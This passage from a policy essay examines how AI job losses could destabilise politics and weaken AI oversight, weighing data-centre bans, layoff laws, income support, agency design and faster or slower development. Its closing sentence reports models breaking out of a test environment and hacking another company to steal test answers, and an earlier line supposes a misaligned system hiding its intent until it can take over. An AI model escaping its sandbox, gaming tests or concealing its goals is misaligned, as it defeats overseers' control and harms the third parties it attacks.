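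Americans who were angry with President Herbert Hoover could vote for another large party that accepted the constitution and offered them help. In Germany, most democratic parties had shared responsibility for unpopular governments, and the parties that bore no responsibility for them wanted to end the republic. Germany had also lost a war and owed reparations, and Germans feared that borrowing would bring back the inflation of 1923. Comparing three countries can't establish which difference mattered most, but the survival of Sweden's democracy suggests that a young democracy need not collapse if its parties can agree on a response.

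In 2026, the United States has the advantage of an old constitution and two parties that alternate in power. But its AI oversight rests mostly on executive orders, much as Brüning's government in Germany relied on emergency decrees. If both parties governed through several years of AI job losses and did little about them, voters might start to look for someone outside the system.

### How anger about AI becomes law

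Opposition to data centres was already changing American law in 2026. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In June, voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, voted on California's first permanent ban, and early results suggested it would pass easily (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (CalMatters, 2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans that Californian authorities had passed or proposed between June and October.

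By 13 November 2026, American voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Forty-one of these votes took place on 3 November, in ten states. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) calls this the largest wave of such votes on record and notes that some disputes have also led to recall elections, in which voters can remove an official early.

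Local opponents succeed partly because a data centre needs land, electricity and a permit. Neighbours know where it will stand and which council will decide, and they can often force a vote. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a public vote on up to $50 billion in bonds for data-centre equipment.

But the cities described in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) were worried mainly about electricity, water and noise, and the votes were not about dangerous AI models. In July, New York's governor ordered the first statewide pause, which lasts up to a year and covers data centres using at least 50 megawatts. The state will use that time to write rules that protect electricity customers, the environment, the grid and local communities, according to *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026).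 None of this requires anyone to find out what a model running in a data centre can do.

Developers can also build elsewhere. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that bans are mostly in metropolitan areas, while developers are increasingly choosing rural areas for new facilities. Boise, Idaho, approved a pause in November although it had no applications for very large data centres. Enough bans could slow the growth of computing power, but a company short of computing power could still release a dangerous model, and it might have more reason to save money on testing.

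Concern about jobs has led to a different set of laws. In September 2026, California banned employers from relying on AI to decide whom to fire and required them to tell workers in writing when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The disclosure rule takes effect in July 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the rule leaves the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged, so it will not make layoffs harder to carry out.

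Employers may not be honest about why they cut jobs. New York began asking companies in 2025 whether their mass layoffs were related to AI, and in the following year none said yes, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet companies across the country cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. The New York form covers only large layoffs in one state, but zero is still suspiciously low. If the Californian notices are more accurate, they will give governments better information and angry workers a clearer idea of whom to blame. Past financial crises suggest that blame makes a political reaction more likely.

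In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a reason why laws on testing are harder to pass. A testing law would impose large costs on a few companies, which would fight it, and give everyone else a small, invisible benefit, which few people would campaign for. Wilson argued that such laws usually need a scandal or crisis to pass, and a politician who knows how to use it.

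The American drug law of 1962 shows how economic anger can lead to testing requirements. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies in 1959, mostly because of their high prices. By 1962 his colleagues had removed most of the price provisions from his bill, and it was close to failing. Then newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The United States had largely escaped because one government reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug. Within three months Congress unanimously passed a law that made companies prove a drug worked before they could sell it, but did almost nothing about prices.

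Anger about jobs could help AI oversight in the same way if legislators already had a bill requiring model testing and a frightening incident drew attention to it. Without such a bill, they would probably pass whatever was ready, such as another layoff-notice requirement. States can also regulate advanced models without unrest. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though it does not require outside testing before a model's release.

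### Whether income support prevents unrest

Unrest might not produce the right laws, so governments may prefer to prevent it by supporting people who lose their income. From 1601 until 1834, England's Old Poor Law required every parish to tax property and support its poor. In *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, Greif and Iyigun (2013) compared relief spending per person in 39 counties at six dates between the 1680s and 1830 with the number of food riots in the years after each date. Counties that spent one standard deviation more, enough to move an average county above roughly five-sixths of the others, had about half as many food riots.

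This result is fragile, because the effect was no longer statistically significant when Greif and Iyigun accounted for changes that affected all counties at the same time. When they left out the years after 1815, the effect was again significant, a reduction of nearly 60%, but the evidence was still fairly weak. After 1815, when the Swing riots broke out under the same system, higher relief spending was associated with more riots. Greif and Iyigun think that relief was by then encouraging population growth, which kept people poor, though counties that expected trouble may also have spent more.

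There is stronger evidence from India, where between 2006 and 2008 the government introduced a scheme that guarantees rural households 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage. Before then, a poor monsoon reduced farm incomes and tended to increase insurgent violence. Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* compares how violence responded to rainfall in each district before and after the scheme arrived, and reports that the link disappeared. People used the scheme when they needed it, since 1% less rain raised participation by about 0.46%. Farm wages also stopped falling in dry years, which helped labourers who never joined the scheme. The Century Foundation's *Reducing Climate Shocks in India Through Social Insurance* reports that armed conflict fell most clearly in the north and east, where Maoist rebels had been fighting for more than thirty years.

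*(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?* finds that the scheme led to a large long-run fall in violence by Maoist rebels, but almost entirely in districts where the local government was already capable of running it. Violence may have increased at first, because villagers who trusted the government more gave the police more information about the rebels. A government would therefore do better to set up income support for displaced workers before a crisis than during one.

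Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) examined the opposite policy, the British government's cuts to welfare benefits from 2010. Districts with many claimants lost far more than others. Fetzer compared voting changes in these districts with those in less affected ones, and also used surveys that followed the same people over time. The cuts raised support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, by about 3.5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of election. Leave won the 2016 referendum by less than four points, and Fetzer concludes that Remain could have won without the cuts.

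Preparations for Brexit later drew staff away from Britain's emergency planning. If Fetzer is right, cuts to benefits indirectly weakened the country's preparation for a pandemic. Many other things influenced the close vote, including immigration and the quality of the two campaigns, so this is a plausible but unproven example of lost income leading to weaker oversight.

These studies concern poor people, and AI may hurt a different group. American unemployment insurance generally pays only people who have recently held a job, so a graduate who hasn't been hired gets nothing. A frustrated law graduate may also want a career more than money, and none of these programmes offered careers.

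Income support is also an expensive way to protect oversight. Paying $25,000 a year to each of the 1.9 million people who would be out of work in the earlier example of a two-year recession would cost $47.5 billion a year. The Institute for Progress estimates that everything the American AI testing centre has been asked to do would cost $84 million, less than one five-hundredth of that amount. There are good reasons to help people who lose their jobs, but a government that mainly wants to keep its AI testers working should start by protecting the testers directly.

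### Protecting the overseers

An agency is easier to weaken if Congress has not written its job into law. The present administration could change the name, purpose and leadership of the federal testing centre, now called CAISI, without asking Congress. A statute could require the centre to test advanced models and give it the power to demand access to them. David Lewis found in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design* (2004) that American agencies with more protection from presidential control lasted longer.

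The drawback is that Congress may be slow to update an outdated law. California's 2025 law covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but better algorithms could produce an equally dangerous model with less. Congress could let the agency adjust such a threshold, though unelected officials would then decide which companies the law covers.

Multi-year funding also lets testing continue when politicians can't agree on a budget. During the 2025 US government shutdown, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation stayed open because neither depends on annual funding from Congress. But if elected representatives can't cut an agency's budget each year, they lose their simplest way of disciplining it.

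Fees from AI companies would give their supervisor steady funding but make it dependent on those companies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, one bank, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of the revenue of its federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The office was lenient with the bank, whose collapse was the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress then abolished the office. Because there are only a handful of leading AI companies, each would supply a much larger share of its supervisor's revenue. Having companies pay a levy to the treasury, regardless of which agency supervises them, would reduce this problem.

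Fixed terms let an agency head report bad news without expecting to be fired for it. But they also keep poor directors in place, and can leave a newly elected president who promised stricter AI rules with an official who opposes them. In the United States, fixed terms may offer little protection. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals, even though the law allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

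Outside evaluators such as METR can keep working through a government crisis, but voters can't remove them and companies can usually end their access. Who pays them also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported illegal readings as legal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment there that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and spot-checked their work. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution. Governments could assign AI evaluators in the same way, though far fewer people are qualified to test an AI model than to measure factory pollution, and many of those who are qualified have worked for the AI companies.

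Dividing oversight among several independent bodies makes it harder for one leader or one mistake to disable it. If each of three bodies had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if there were also a 10% chance of an upheaval that disabled all three at once, the chance of missing the model would rise to nearly 11%. Extra bodies therefore add little protection against upheaval if they all depend on the same budget, building or president.

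Bodies that review AI models can also obstruct one another. If three bodies each independently flagged 10% of safe models by mistake, and any one of them could block a release, they would block 27% of safe models. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut that to about 3%, but would let through more of the dangerous ones.

An institution in another country is the least likely to fail in the same crisis. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models. Outside help has worked before. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States paid to secure its nuclear weapons under the Nunn-Lugar programme. But the British institute can't order an American company to stop a release, and American voters have no say in who runs it.

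## The case for developing AI faster

Stronger agencies would make the critical window less dangerous. Getting through it sooner would also reduce the danger, and some researchers argue that even a very cautious person should therefore want technology to advance quickly.

### Less time exposed to danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a particular condition, and it grows with the time spent in it. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a change, and taking longer doesn't generally increase the risk. Someone crossing a minefield runs a step risk, because the danger depends on where they put their feet. If someone is shooting at them, they also run a state risk, which gives them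 a reason to hurry.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state risk and step risk to AI. A model already in use poses a state risk, which adds up over time because the model could do harm in any month. Training a stronger model poses a step risk because nobody yet knows how it will behave, and that risk depends on how far the model advances, not on how fast. Slower development prolongs exposure to the state risk and does not by itself reduce the step risk. For example, if the state risk is 1% a year and the step risk is 10%, taking ten years instead of five raises the total state risk from about 4.9% to 9.6% and leaves the step risk at 10%.

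Political instability is partly a state risk, meaning a risk that grows with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. Each year in which AI is dangerous and governments are weak gives a president another chance to use riots as a pretext for emergency powers. If faster development shortened that period and changed nothing else, it would make a catastrophe less likely. But faster development would probably also put more people out of work at once, and halving the number of dangerous years would not reduce the total risk if each year became twice as dangerous.

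*Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, explains that in 2014 he considered rapid progress in computer hardware undesirable, largely because the state risks of a world without advanced AI seemed low compared with the step risk of creating it.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without an operation, but whom the operation might kill at once. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

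That calculation counts only people alive today. It is also an argument for accepting a high chance of catastrophe, so it is little help to someone trying to avoid one. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than readers might expect from the 97% figure. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AI capable of transforming the world, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his model, safety research advances fastest just after such systems exist, so a month of waiting improves safety most then. Developers would keep testing during the pause, launching early if the system passed and waiting longer if it failed.

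This plan needs someone who can pause development at the right moment. Bostrom notes that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If the fast stage put millions of people out of work and brought down one or two governments, there might be nobody left with the authority to order the pause.

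### Growth as a way to buy safety

People tend to pay more for safety as they get richer, because giving up other spending matters less to them. Families struggling to buy food, for example, won't pay much to monitor new diseases. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) builds this idea into an economic model in which faster progress can improve humanity's chance of survival.

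The argument first assumes that there is no safety policy and that the chance of a catastrophe each year depends only on how advanced technology is. If that chance never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, whatever the pace. If it falls towards zero at some level of technology, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level on the way there. Stopping would be the worst choice, because the world would stay in danger forever. Even a return to the technology of 1924 would mostly force people to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

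The full model adds a choice between consumption and safety:

C = A × x

δ = k × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which determines how much people could consume. They consume a share x of that amount, which gives C, and sacrifice the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky process. Here k is a constant, and δ is the chance of catastrophe per year, which rises as technology improves and falls as people sacrifice more consumption for safety.

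The result depends on three main assumptions:

- **Safety measures work well enough.** If β is greater than α, a society can reduce the danger by keeping its old standard of living and spending all its gains on safety.
- **Extra consumption loses value quickly as people get richer.** Otherwise, they never become willing to give up enough of it, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run.
- **Whoever sets x chooses well.** This planner may care little about the distant future, but always weighs the next bit of consumption correctly against the value of surviving.

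At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and consumption matters more to them, and the danger rises as technology advances. As people grow richer, they have more to lose and need extra consumption less, so safety spending grows and the danger falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is growth that leads to safety", because faster growth brings the safer years forward.

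In one simulation, technology improves by 2% a year and the chance of catastrophe is currently 0.1% a year. That annual risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's overall chance of survival is roughly 65%. A sudden jump equal to ten years of progress would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, and a modest amount of extra danger from political upheaval would cancel that gain.

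The danger in the simulation also lasts much longer than the critical window for AI. With the same settings, it eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The public must also be extraordinarily patient. In the long run, people let their consumption grow by 0.8% a year when it could grow by 2%, and a century after the turning point they consume less than a third of what they could. The French protests against a higher fuel tax suggest that real voters would be less patient.

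Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster progress typically raises risk only with "sufficiently extreme policy failures or direct contributions of acceleration to risk". Economic and political instability could cause both.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of policy failure in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace, even when technology speeds up. Slow progress then leaves some chance of survival, but fast enough progress makes a catastrophe certain. A government that has lost its experts and can't get a law through a divided parliament may be closer to this example than to the ideal planner. Policy was probably not ideal even before any upheaval. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments' response to such risks is far from the best one, even for people who give little weight to the future.

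Wealth may not make countries more cautious if they fear each other. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the paper, objected that a country afraid of being conquered may spend money on dangerous technology however rich it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model doesn't cover this case, because its planner has no rivals.

The second exception they consider is danger from developing new technologies, which is close to Bostrom's step risk. They use ζ (zeta) to measure how strongly the yearly danger rises with the pace of progress. The table shows what would happen if progress through a dangerous stretch of technology doubled in speed while safety policy stayed the same.

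| ζ | Danger per year | Total danger over the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halved |
| 1 | 2 times as high | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
| 2 | 4 times as high | 2 times as high |

The concern about instability amounts to claiming that ζ is above 1 for AI. Two waves of job losses in the same year, for example, may do more than twice the damage of one, whereas a gap of five years would let people retrain and governments recover. Nobody has measured ζ. Even if it is above 1, good policy could make speed safe, because some precautions guard against several dangers at once, though this again relies on a government that responds well. Testing sewage for new diseases, for instance, costs the same whether one risky experiment is under way or ten.

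Finally, the model assumes that all technology speeds up together, so its result doesn't cover faster AI without matching progress in vaccines, computer security or the training of inspectors. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises the alternative of spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the rate of growth. That would lower the peak risk rather than shorten the dangerous period.

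In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against stopping technological progress altogether, but a much weaker one for speeding up AI, because going faster may add risk beyond a certain rate, and nobody knows whether AI has passed that rate.

### Whether growth would calm politics

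If AI made most people richer, they might have less reason to riot. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people become more tolerant, more generous to the poor and more committed to democracy when living standards are rising for most of them. In Friedman's account, people compare their income with their own past income and with other people's. Growth can raise nearly everyone above their past income, but it can't raise everyone above their neighbours. When incomes rise, people worry less about their rank and are more willing to let others move up, but they defend their rank when incomes stagnate.

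Friedman's American examples include the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which Congress passed during a long boom, and the spread of racial segregation laws in the hard times of the late nineteenth century. Friedman treats the 1930s as an exception, since the Depression produced the New Deal.

Growth could also pay for compensation. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so an extra percentage point of growth would add about $300 billion in the first year. Federal taxes take about 17% of output, so they would raise about $50 billion from the extra output. That would be just enough to cover the income support in the earlier example of a two-year recession, though the government would collect less if most of the extra output became profits.

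But a country's economy can grow while some of its workers are ruined. *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse* (Skidelsky, 2024) recounts that Britain lost 250,000 handloom jobs between 1820 and 1860, while average incomes rose. The economist Nassau Senior advised the weavers to "get out of that branch of production". Many instead joined the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote that sometimes turned violent.

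Friedman's theory also suggests that a basic payment may not be enough. If people judge their income by what they used to have, an accountant who earned $90,000 and now receives $25,000 from the government has suffered a large loss, however fast the economy is growing. To have the calming effect Friedman describes, compensation would have to come close to the old salary or lead to a new career.

Very fast growth may be destabilising in itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) argues that the main danger from AI is that states collapse if thousands of years' worth of economic change happens in a couple of months. That scenario is extreme, but Friedman's evidence comes from economies that grew by a few per cent a year, so we can't infer from it how people would react to growth of 30%.

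### Better government and less careful rivals

AI might also help governments cope with the upheaval it causes. An employment office could use it to process claims in hours, and a testing agency could use it to search millions of records for signs of misuse. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could predict the consequences of major decisions and help countries avoid war. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing bureaucracy that makes it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI.

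Officials could do much of this with models that already exist, so the benefit doesn't require companies to build stronger ones sooner. Officials often lack access to the models and the skill to use them. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had to wait for access to Mythos. Officials should also limit what they delegate. They can safely let AI sort benefit claims, because people can check a sample, but before an agency relies on an AI system to judge whether other AI systems are safe, it has to know whether it can trust the answer.

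Today's governments may also handle the AI transition better than those in power after a delay. Americans trust the federal government far less than they once did, and the cybersecurity agency CISA has lost many of its staff. If this decline continues, the critical window would be more dangerous in 2036 than in 2028. But governments can also recover, as American banking supervision did in the 1930s, and a delay would give Congress time to create a regulator with real powers. The effect of a delay therefore depends on whether governments use the time to improve.

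The most pressing form of the argument concerns competition with other countries. Gan cites estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. If the United States alone paused for longer than that, China could take the lead. *AI acceleration* reports that Aschenbrenner is particularly worried about authoritarian control if China gets superintelligence first.

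This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country. It doesn't show that the leading country should go faster, because by the same estimates it could spend several months on safety and stay ahead. Speeding up may not lengthen the lead if the rival copies the results or speeds up too. The argument also depends on the leader being the more careful country. American companies submit their models for government testing voluntarily, while China's government reviews public chatbots before launch, though largely for political content.

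### Using job losses to win support for a ban

The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) want faster automation for a very different reason. They hope it will make people angry enough to stop AI. In *Automation and its Discontents*, they argue that mass job losses could unite workers around the world behind a lasting ban on research into the most advanced systems.

Their article responds to *AI Survival Stories* (2025), which proposed that campaigners let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reject this partly because it means letting people be seriously harmed. Accidents are also unpredictable. Companies could dismiss a small one as a technical fault, and a huge one might come too late. A misaligned system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to take over without warning. Job losses are more likely than such accidents and harder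 to dismiss.

Job losses would have to be fast. In a slow transition, people find new work, governments make small concessions, and workers who lose out may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that opponents of advanced AI might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI use, and a universal basic income. Once enough workers had lost their jobs or expected to, campaigners would direct the workers' anger towards a ban. Trade unions would be the core of the movement, and small businesses might join if AI threatened them too. Unions might also coordinate across borders better than a small group of AI safety experts could.

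Sterri and Skjelbred concede that this could multiply existential risk in three ways:

1. More skilled people would be out of work, and some of them might use AI to commit atrocities.
2. Economic turmoil could bring authoritarian or fascist movements to power, making it harder for countries to agree on a ban.
3. International tension and unstable governments could raise the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

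They nevertheless doubt that slowing automation would be better. Workers are hard to organise against a threat they can't yet see. A ban on using AI at work would leave companies free to keep developing it in private, and when the ban collapsed, much more capable systems would reach the economy all at once. That is a reasonable objection to restricting only the use of AI, but it doesn't apply to slowing research and use together.

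Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how much the upheaval adds to the risk when no ban follows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without a ban and 2% with one, and there is a 10% chance of a ban. The overall risk is 9.2%. If rapid automation tripled the chance of a ban to 30%, the overall risk would fall to 7.6%, provided the upheaval did no other harm. But if it also raised the risk without a ban from 10% to a little over 12%, the whole gain would disappear, and any larger increase would leave the overall risk higher than before.

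#### Whether it would be right

Sterri and Skjelbred call the strategy "ethically dubious" but less objectionable than exploiting accidents. Most people accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives them proper notice, largely because automation makes nearly everyone better off in the long run.

That justification doesn't apply well to this strategy. The campaigners would want a ban before AI had delivered most of its long-run benefits, so the workers would be harmed without the usual compensation. A firm that automates also doesn't need its former employees to suffer, and loses nothing if the government supports them generously. The campaigners' strategy relies on workers' suffering to produce the ban, which is why Sterri and Skjelbred suggest opposing the programmes that would relieve it. Union members would have good reason to feel used if they learned that supposed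 allies had lobbied against unemployment support.

#### Whether it could stay secret

Workers would be unlikely to follow people who helped put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred see this problem and propose that one group of AI safety advocates speed up automation while another builds an alliance with unions. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the public finding out.

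The plan appears in an academic journal, which makes it harder to keep secret. An AI company that wanted to break up the alliance could send the article to every union in it. Even advocates who had nothing to do with the plan might then struggle to convince people that they cared about jobs.

#### Whether the backlash would come in time

AI could become dangerous before it has replaced enough workers to cause a backlash, because developers can build more capable models without waiting for other companies to reorganise. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that advanced AI is so expensive that investors will stop funding it unless they see profits, so developers have to sell useful products while they work towards it. They conclude that widespread automation should come before the most dangerous systems.

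Evidence from 2026 gives that reply little support. METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic while American layoffs were still unusually low. A company can also earn a great deal from products that make programmers more productive without replacing most of them. However, fear of losing work may spread before the losses do, and Sterri and Skjelbred also rely on this. For example, American film and television writers went on strike in 2023, when few if any of them had lost a job to AI.

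The writers won limits on how studios use AI, and people who fear for their jobs tend to ask for this kind of protection at work. A ban on research is a much larger demand and would help them less immediately. If the movement settled for restrictions on the use of AI, it would get the policy that Sterri and Skjelbred consider dangerous. They also worry that a labour-led ban lasting decades could stall or even forbid alignment research, because people would see that research as a step towards the systems that took their jobs.

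Whittlestone suggests that bans might gain support more easily if people believed human control over the world was at stake. Campaigners could make that case openly and without opposing help for the unemployed, though a possible loss of control is much harder to picture than a lost job.

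## The case for developing AI more slowly

A ban would need a mass movement, but governments have sometimes tried to slow an economic change without expecting to stop it. From the late fifteenth century, English landlords enclosed open fields and common land and turned much of it into sheep pasture because wool was profitable. Sheep need few people to tend them, so many villagers lost their work and homes. The Tudor and early Stuart monarchs opposed enclosure for more than a century, but landlords continued it.

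Nineteenth-century historians concluded that the policy against enclosure had failed. The economic historian Karl Polanyi disagreed in *The Great Transformation* (1944), arguing that a policy may slow a change it can't stop, and that the speed often matters as much as the direction. Enclosure eventually made England richer, because wool supported a weaving industry that led to cotton mills and the Industrial Revolution. But whether it ruined the villagers depended on whether they lost their livelihoods faster than they could find new ones. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* describes this as almost a mathematical model comparing the rate of economic change with the rate of social adaptation. It adds that slowing a change has economic costs, which Polanyi's modern admirers often ignore.

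Polanyi's evidence that the policy worked is thin. He concedes that the laws never seriously obstructed enclosure. Landlords packed juries with their own servants, and some avoided a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field of grass. The monarchs also gave relief to people who had lost their land, which may have done more than the laws to keep the peace.

The principle doesn't depend on the Tudors, though, since losing the same number of jobs faster leaves more people out of work at once.

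### Institutions that can't speed up

Governments also need time to adapt. In Forethought's paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the years since 1925 happening ten times as fast. In that version, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

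People and many institutions would keep to their old pace while events moved ten times faster. If they sped up too, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Rules require some of the delays. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

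Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes a similar point about politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a two-year term in the House of Representatives would cover about as much AI progress as four years did at the old rate.

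MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up unevenly. Computational biology would advance quickly because AI can do much of it without experiments, while developing drugs would still require slow trials. AI might therefore speed up the design of a dangerous virus much more than the testing of a vaccine against it. They don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall, and they think AI advisers could help people make decisions.

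### Slower development and slower use

"Slowing AI" can mean that companies take longer to build more capable models or that employers take longer to use existing ones, and either can happen without the other. Slower development gives overseers time to design tests, hire inspectors and pass laws, while slower use gives workers time to retrain and students time to choose other careers.

| Policy | Time for overseers | Time for workers |
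|---|---|---|
| Companies wait before training a more capable model | More | Little more at first |
| Employers must give long notice before replacing staff with AI | About the same | More |
| Governments limit the total computing power for AI | More | More |
| Companies move staff and chips from AI research to spreading current models | More | Less |

Delaying AI development would help workers only a little at first, because many employers have barely begun to use the AI they can already buy. Protecting office jobs would probably do little to slow research, because companies could keep improving their models in private, as Sterri and Skjelbred warn.

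Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, favour the combination in the last row of the table if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move people and computing power from that research to spreading existing AI through the economy and to safety work, such as fixing flaws in widely used software. The public would get more of AI's benefits while its most dangerous uses in research slowed down.

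This plan could put people out of work sooner by spreading existing AI faster, and the resulting upheaval could weaken the government that has to enforce the research limits. The plan would be safer if it also helped displaced workers find new jobs. Fist and Khan also worry that a government with no plan might respond to a frightening acceleration with a crude measure. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would hold back useful AI along with risky research.

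### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show why people who agree that upheaval is dangerous can disagree about how long the transition should take.

Suppose AI displaces 20% of all workers at a steady pace, and the economy can re-employ 3% of all workers each year. A three-year transition would end with 11% still displaced (20 − 3 × 3), a five-year transition with 5%, and a ten-year transition with none. Suppose also that the chance of serious political upheaval in these three cases is 60%, 30% and 10% respectively.

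The risk of catastrophe might accumulate over time (a "state risk"), at 1% for each calm year and 3% for each year of upheaval. Or it might come from a single step, such as handing control of AI research to AI, with a 5% chance of catastrophe in calm conditions and 15% during upheaval.

| Length of transition | Backlog of jobs | Chance of upheaval | Catastrophic risk if danger builds up each year | Catastrophic risk if danger comes once |
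|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11% | 60% | 6.6% | 11% |
| 5 years | 5% | 30% | 8% | 8% |
| 10 years | 0% | 10% | 12% | 6% |

For the three-year transition, the average yearly risk is 2.2% (0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 3%), which adds up to 6.6% over the three years. Adding the yearly risks slightly overstates the totals but doesn't change their ranking.

Slowing the transition lowers the total risk if the danger comes only once, but raises it if the danger builds up each year. Upheaval triples the danger in both cases, so the difference comes from the number of years. Going from three years to ten lowers the average yearly risk from 2.2% to 1.2%, but people live with that risk for more than three times as long. Even if the fast transition made upheaval certain and the slow one ruled it out, three years at 3% would add up to 9% and ten years at 1% to 10%. When the danger comes only once, the extra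 years add no risk, so slowing down helps by making upheaval less likely.

The yearly figures assume that the critical window lasts as long as the job losses do. If employers spread the job losses over ten years but researchers still prove their safeguards after three, the yearly risk applies for only three years and adds up to 3.6% (3 × 1.2%), well below the 6.6% for the fast transition. Slower adoption of AI in workplaces would therefore be safer whether the danger accumulates each year or arises only once, as long as it doesn't prolong the critical window. Unless the extra time makes each year less dangerous, slower development is harder to justify on these numbers, because it may well prolong the window.

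Helping people find work faster could make some of the delay unnecessary. If the economy could absorb 5% a year instead of 3%, a five-year transition would leave no backlog. With a 10% chance of upheaval, the one-off danger would be 6%, the same as for a ten-year transition without the extra help.

### What AI companies have proposed

Current proposals from AI companies and their staff concern development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, such as ways to verify compliance, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. A week earlier, OpenAI had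 revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test.

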